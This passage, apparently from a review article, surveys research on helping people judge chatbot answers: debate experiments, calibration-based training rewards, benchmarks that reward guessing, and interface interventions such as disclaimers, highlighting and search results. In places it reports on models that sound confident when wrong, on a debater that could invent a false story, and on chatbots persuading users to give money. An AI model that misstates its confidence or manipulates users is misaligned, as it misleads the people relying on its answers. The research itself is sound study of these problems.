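More persuasive models can also help people find the truth if another model argues against them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY questions, but its judges could not see the story. In debates, two copies of a model argued for different answers. In "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and options.

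Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. With language models as judges, this raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. Debaters benefited more from the selection when they were arguing for the right answer, and consultants when they were arguing for the wrong one. The researchers did not test whether the same happened with human judges.

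Debate also did better than consultancy in newer experiments with people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate judges started about ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

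An ordinary chatbot user has no second model arguing the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy. The user should do better than those judges, because a chatbot is not normally assigned the wrong answer half the time. But in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software marked each quotation that matched the story, and judges knew to trust only the marked ones. Chatbot users lack this safeguard. Without it, Khan and colleagues expect that a debater defending a wrong answer could make up a different story.

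## Training models so that wording matches accuracy

Training on approval can teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right. Developers can instead train it to hedge when it is more likely to be wrong, so that its confident sentences are true more often than its hedged ones. Models already do this a little. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, but this was more than the 11.1% of right answers they hedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Still, the wording separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When prompts left out information needed to answer the question, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

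### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model also state the probability, q, that its answer was right. They subtracted the squared error of this probability from the reward:

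reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The expected reward is highest when the model states 60%. More generally, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the accurate probability. The expected reward is then p², so the model also benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

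Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other penalties would allow the same strategy even with both parts. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, the answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

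Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

| | Correctness reward | Correctness reward, separate model estimates confidence | Calibration reward |
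|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trained task | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, trained task | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUC, trained task | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, new tasks | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, new tasks | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUC, new tasks | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The figures in the first column imply that the model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE on the trained task only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. But on new tasks, the model trained with the calibration reward still stated confidence that was off by 21 points on average. When it answered the same question several times, it sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence.

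### Long answers and readers' forecasts

A paragraph can contain a dozen claims, so a single probability doesn't describe it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore define a model as linguistically calibrated for a reader if the forecasts the reader makes after reading its text are calibrated.

They trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, the model wrote several paragraphs on the same question, and another language model merged them into one that expressed confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the band Alt-J and 5% named Blur, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in Alt-J. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to imitate these merged paragraphs.

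In the second step, the model wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The main part of the reward was:

log(reader's probability for the correct answer)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer. A paragraph that leaves her 60% sure of that answer gets a reward of −0.5, while one that leaves her only 1% sure gets −4.6. A logarithm is safe here because the reward rises with her belief in the correct answer, so the model gains nothing by deliberately writing something wrong.

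Band and colleagues then had people answer trivia questions using the paragraphs. Readers were about as accurate with this model (60.1%) as with a version of Llama trained only to be factual (59.6%), but their ECE was 0.116 instead of 0.404. An ECE of 0.404 implies that people who read the ordinary paragraphs were almost completely sure of their answers. The instructions told participants to ignore their own knowledge, which would make them rely more on the text, so the benefit could be smaller for readers who know something about the subject.

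The training carried over only partly to other tasks. With simulated readers, ECE on biomedical questions was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the factual version. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the calibrated model expressed doubt about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. He was born in South Africa, so the hedge was appropriate, but the biography would still have misled readers.

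### Rewards that discount length and formatting

Both of these methods need questions with known answers. For other questions, developers depend on human preferences, but they can try to stop the reward model from paying for length and formatting. One way is to estimate how much a style feature adds to the reward, much as Arena does for votes, and subtract it:

adjusted reward = reward − γ × style

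In the earlier example, full polish added 0.40 to the reward, while the same effort spent on accuracy added 0.05. Subtracting 0.4 × polish would leave only correctness. If the developer underestimates the weight and subtracts 0.3 × polish, full polish still adds 0.10, twice as much as the gain from accuracy. If the developer subtracts 0.5 × polish, removing all polish raises the reward by 0.10, so the model may learn to write badly before it learns to be accurate. The estimate has to be within 0.05 of the true weight for improving accuracy to raise the reward more than changing the polish does.

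It is hard to correct precisely for length, because long answers may be long for good reasons. There may also be little left to reward after the correction, as with the web questions that Singhal and colleagues rebalanced for length. Even a perfect correction would only stop training from adding polish that the content doesn't justify, and would not make a confident sentence more likely to be true than a hedged one.

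### Whether models use hedges consistently

Most of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' experiments were fairly unambiguous, such as percentages. Ordinary hedges are vaguer, but readers could still learn to interpret them if a model applied each one consistently. For example, a model might say "probably" only when its answer has about a 70% chance of being right.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) used seven models and seven sets of questions to calculate how often answers containing phrases such as "probably" were right. They then used the figures for each phrase to predict the accuracy of other answers. The average calibration error was 8 percentage points for new questions from the same set and 18 points for questions from a different set. Answers containing the same phrase tended to be less accurate on sets that were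 harder for the model. The accuracy that "probably" indicates therefore seems to depend on the kind of question, so a reader who learned its meaning from history questions could misjudge an answer about law.

Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using any phrase that came with a correct answer less than 10% of the time. This is not much of a failing, because six of the seven question sets were multiple choice, and random guesses on those would usually be right more than 10% of the time.

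A phrase could reflect a model's own confidence even if that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of new answers that did not contradict it. When they used the average confidence behind a phrase to predict the model's confidence in sentences containing it, the error was 8 to 16 points within a set of questions and 12 to 29 points across sets.

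Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across tasks, but this was partly because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Excluding that category lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers may therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

A model can also contain useful information about its accuracy that its wording doesn't express. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the stated confidence of the model trained only for correctness had an AUC of 0.50 on the trained task, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUC of 0.72. Even if training closed this gap, a phrase that covers 55% to 85% would hide differences within that range, and readers disagree about what such phrases mean. The rule that Steyvers and colleagues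 simulated uses the model's internal probability to select a phrase, instead of letting the model choose its own words, but it needs different thresholds for different models.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers have less reason to train for calibrated wording if it lowers their models' scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that it does on most tests. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might score abstaining below an answer containing errors.

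OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

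Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and one of 90% requires 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

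The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but not that the tests are the main reason models sound confident. Human approval also rewards confident answers. Developers can resist the incentive to guess, since GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

Some tests now penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark that cites Kalai and colleagues, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to its difficult questions. The company now lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. A low rate does not show that a model is accurate, since a model that declined every question would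 never give a wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues wanted changes to the main scoreboards, not just more specialised tests. Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index has moved in this direction. Version 5.0 gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations, according to the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, equivalent to an 80% confidence threshold. It doesn't tell the products about the penalty, so it measures how readily they abstain in normal use.

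Researchers have also trained models to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. An early attempt failed because the model behaved the same whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause. For each question, the training algorithm took the rewards for several answers, subtracted their average from each one and divided by their standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones end up at +1 and the wrong ones at −1 whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

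He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their small Qwen3 model declined grew from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still well below the 90% specified in the prompt.

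### What calibrated wording costs

A more cautious model also gives fewer right answers. On those averages, the model would give about 55 right and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions at the lowest threshold, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the highest. Losing 14 right answers to avoid 16 wrong ones is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good. Band and colleagues point out that a hedged answer can be more useful than a refusal, because the reader still gets a plausible claim and some idea of how likely it is to be true.

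A developer could lose users to a rival whose model sounds more confident. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which annotators often preferred confident answers to hedged ones. But people who find out which answers were right can learn to rely on wording that matches accuracy, as players in the trivia games did. A calibrated model may therefore compete better in programming, where users often discover errors, than in areas where they rarely do.

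Precise statements of confidence can also be awkward to read. Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." A developer might avoid such phrasing by adding a general warning to every answer, but then readers can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and hedges 30 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Its hedged answers are right 50% of the time and its unhedged answers 93% of the time. If it hedged all 100, a reader who wanted to check every hedged answer would have to check 100 instead of 30.

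## Interface changes that separate presentation from reliability

An interface can help people judge answers even if the model stays the same. It can show how reliable an answer is, warn that the model makes mistakes, make checking easier, or get people to think before they accept an answer. A change improves people's judgment only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. If both fall equally, people have become more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

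### A disclaimer, highlighting and a hidden answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions on the same questions. They gave 400 people in the United States two hard LSAT reasoning questions and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. People answered, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was good or bad.

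One group saw the advice unchanged. Another saw the advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information." A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group got the argument without the answer, so they had to work out which option it supported or do the final calculation themselves. The table covers LSAT questions where the person's first answer differed from the advice.

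| | Advice only | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 10 | 27 | 14 | 21 |

Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and on right advice by 14, so it mostly made people more cautious. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the two rates (p = 0.04).

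A one-line disclaimer would be very easy to add, but the evidence for it is weak. The study used only two LSAT questions, and correct advice contradicted a person's first answer only about 65 times in each group. With so many comparisons, one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars, and none of the interventions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears under every answer.

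Leaving out the answer worked less well for the jars. The share of people who moved their estimate at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. Many may have decided that doing the last calculation themselves was not worth the effort.

The disclaimer took people little extra time, while the other two interventions took significantly more. For the jars, relative to the time spent on their first attempt, people who had to finish the calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice as those who saw it unchanged. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also made it seem less accurate and lowered people's ratings of how confident it made them.

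### Confidence labels and highlighted words

Highlighting depends on a good estimate of which words are likely to be wrong. Bo and colleagues marked words in red when their probability was below about 37% (a log probability below −1) and in pink when it was between about 37% and 61%. But a model may give "big" a low probability because "large" would do as well, and it may give a false claim a high probability. The colours therefore partly reflect choices of wording, and readers who see a word marked "uncertain" have no reason to suspect this.

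A label for the whole answer avoids this problem. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase like "Plant experts agree." The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

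People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw a sign of low confidence. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. The signs affected trust in right and wrong answers similarly, as random signs would be expected to.

Informative signs of confidence would do better, but perhaps not by much. If every right answer signalled high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, the gap in perceived accuracy would grow from about 0.15 points to 0.3. People might respond more strongly after learning that the signs were reliable, and they might stop paying attention to a system that misled them. When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by 1.4 points on average, and it fell further if the chatbot had seemed confident.

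The researchers suggest that cautious labels may be safer for this reason. But a label that is cautious about everything has the same drawback as a model that hedges every sentence.

People may also interpret "85% confident" in different ways. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or based on the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

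### Warnings about health answers

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better than the usual short disclaimer. Of their 500 US participants, 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes." The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. Some cards covered general risks, and others covered risks specific to health. Some participants also read about how models generate text. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

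People who had seen the cards trusted language models less for health information, averaging 2.73 out of 5 compared with 3.13. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model. Their confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 among those who saw only the standard line, a difference that was not significant.

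It isn't necessarily a failure that people's confidence didn't change, because they were already fairly confident, perhaps more than they should have been, and more confidence without better decisions would be worse. The more serious gap is that the researchers didn't measure whether people accepted right and wrong answers, so lower trust could mean that people would catch more errors or that they would ignore good advice about diabetes.

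People showed some signs of becoming selective about which tasks they preferred language models for. For medical questions, the cards reduced people's preference for language models over ordinary search, but they did not reduce it for emotional companionship. After seeing the cards, people who knew more about AI were more confident in their decisions, while those who enjoy analytical thinking less were less confident.

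### Search results beside the answer

A warning leaves users to check an answer themselves, whereas an interface can show evidence beside it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 people in the United States rate nine answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to questions about which misconceptions are common. Three answers were right, three slightly wrong and three very wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves.

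| Average rating (1 to 5) | No search results | Results provided | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of right answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of slightly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of very wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Overall opinion of the model | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers but not of right ones, and people who searched for themselves also rated right answers higher. This is the clearest case of an intervention that improved judgment instead of just lowering trust. However, people still rated slightly wrong answers above the middle of the scale, and the experiment did not measure whether they would act on the answers.

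The search results were also unusually useful, since about 91% of them included a correct answer to the question. People in the third group had to upload a screenshot of their search, so they couldn't skip searching as ordinary users can. The first page of results also may not answer a question about a user's own circumstances. If the page opens with an answer from a similar model, that answer may repeat the first model's mistake.

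Participants who had the means to notice the model's errors liked it less, although its answers were no worse. This result is awkward for developers, but Nahar and colleagues note that the extra reading may also have lowered the ratings, and that people who want the information might appreciate being able to check it.

### Personas that prompt checking

A chatbot's conversational style might encourage people to open its sources. Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, expected a scientific tone to sound authoritative and discourage checking. They had 57 people read a scripted conversation about coffee and heart health in either a scientific or a friendly style. One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error, but every answer linked to two pages with accurate information.

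Most participants (38 of 57) opened no links. They viewed source pages more often with the friendly chatbot (p = 0.007), but persona alone did not predict how many different links they opened. Persona also had no significant effect on accuracy, agreement with the chatbot or trust, so there is no evidence that the extra page views helped anyone reject the error. Satisfaction was about the same for both personas.

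Even the evidence for an increase in page views is weak. Four people viewed source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least two fifths of all views, and the statistical model had 18 coefficients for 57 people. The pattern also reversed among participants with low health literacy, who checked sources more with the scientific chatbot, possibly because they found its answers harder to understand.

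A friendly persona could also do harm. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed with wrong answers more when the persona was warm, but how much they checked the answers did not clearly change.

### Thinking before accepting

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where people use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs." An AI system can interrupt users in a similar way by hiding its answer until they have given their own, or by making them wait.

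Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did. But people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, though they may need the help least.

Reducing overreliance does not necessarily improve judgment, because people may also reject more correct answers. This risk is especially relevant when people answer before seeing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues found that they often keep their first answer even when the AI is right. Bo and colleagues also had everyone answer first, so even their group without an intervention had some protection against overreliance that ordinary chatbot users lack.

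Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also cites research in which people were better at judging claims when the AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can make people follow automated advice less critically, and mentions doctors who stop paying attention after too many alerts.

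A deliberate delay is easy to add and can encourage scrutiny if people use the time to work on the question, which gives them something to compare with the answer. But people who just wait may conclude that the model is thinking hard, as some participants did in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The delay could then make every answer more appealing. Hard-to-read fonts, another attempt to slow people down, did not make them reason better.

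### Teaching people how models learn

Training users, unlike changing an interface, could help them with any chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. In the last stage, they experience how training on approval favours some answers over others.

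The researchers had 274 people either complete the tutorial or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. The odds of the chatbot persuading someone were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video (p = 0.045). If it persuaded half the people who watched the video, it would persuade about 37% of those who took the tutorial.

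On a seven-point scale, trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70 after the tutorial and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. These falls were not significantly different, so a greater loss of trust does not explain the tutorial's effect. But persuasion also became less common in the charity conversations, so people may have grown more resistant to requests in general. Among people who gave money, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause than those who had watched the video. This might reflect better judgment, but the comparison excludes people who gave nothing.

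Someone may also learn to resist a sales pitch and still be unable to spot a false claim about a drug. The conversations took place soon after the tutorial, so the experiment does not show how long its effect lasts. In the hotel task, people who had taken the tutorial spent about a third longer with the chatbot, possibly because they compared options more carefully.

### How often people check or challenge answers

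The best large-scale evidence of how users behave when left to themselves comes from the recorded conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed. Of 368,644 replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% questioned the answer ("What is your source?") or disputed it. In the rest, users continued without expressing doubt.

The 29% figure is not the share of chatbot answers that people verify, because it leaves out answers that users never replied to and replies that did not engage with a claim. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the same system that may have made the mistake. But the figure misses any checking outside the chat. In the survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, about 95% of 1,000 US chatbot users said they verified answers at least sometimes but not always, most often by looking for more information online.

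The next table shows how some features of an answer relate to the user's reply. A value of 1.47 means that checks were 47% more common, relative to acceptances, when the answer had that feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Contains a web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Contains a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests verifying | 1.23 | 1.24 |
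| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses strong confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Disclaimers and suggestions to verify an answer may prompt some people to check it. But models probably add them more often when a topic is difficult or disputed, and users may question answers on such topics anyway. The small figures for uncertainty contrast with the large effects of hedges in the trivia games.

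The task predicted users' reactions somewhat better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the answer in more than 70% of those exchanges. This group included about 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help and 5% of those that began with a request for writing. This may be because users can see when code fails but have no similar test for an essay.

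### How a safeguard becomes a style cue

A safeguard can raise trust even among people who never use it. One participant in the coffee study was satisfied with the chatbot because "it also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it." A person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Random citations raised trust in a similar way.

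Whether such a feature does more good than harm depends on how many people use it. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers without links, 70% with links they don't open, and 30% after opening one. If a share *o* of people open a link, they accept this percentage of wrong answers overall:

70 − 40*o*

Links reduce acceptance of errors only if more than a quarter of people open one. If 10% do, which is roughly the rate at which participants checked citations in the study by Ding and colleagues, acceptance would rise from 60% to 66%. Real links may reassure people less than these figures assume, since sources reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers even though most participants opened none.

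Signals of accuracy can have the same problem. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports that people trusted a model more when they saw factuality scores, in any of six displays, than when they saw none. Trust fell among people who had first rated the answer as accurate and rose among those who had not. The scores may have corrected both groups, but people who give extreme ratings often give more moderate ones the second time, even without scores.

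*HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a model highlights the facts in a question and the parts of its answer that rely on them. The researchers warn that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. As a possible remedy, they had another model rate its confidence in each highlight. It gave low ratings to 13.8% of highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% in right ones. But it gave high ratings to 73% of the highlights in wrong answers, so people reading those answers would still see mostly high ratings.

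A chatbot can also sound well sourced without providing anything to check. Biswas and Lin's software detected references to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggests that about a third of the detected references were false alarms, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Some links may be missing from the saved records. Even so, measures of transparency should count phrases like "research suggests" separately from sources that people can open.

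### Plain presentation of the same content

An interface could remove style cues instead of adding a safeguard. A plain view might keep every claim in an answer but drop the headings, friendly remarks and emphatic wording.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea. In *The Decision to Verify*, people agreed less with the neutral chatbot than with the warm one, but the difference was about the same for right and wrong answers. People still accepted most of Theta's wrong answers without the explanations and sources, and they lost evidence they could have used to find a mistake.

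Bo, Nahar, Degachi and their colleagues did not compare an ordinary chatbot answer with a plain version that made the same claims. Such a test would be useful because style might hide errors, as an assertive tone seemed to in the study by Hosking and colleagues, as well as make people more trusting. If a plain version made errors easier to notice, it would lower acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. Researchers would have to confirm that the plain version kept all the original claims.
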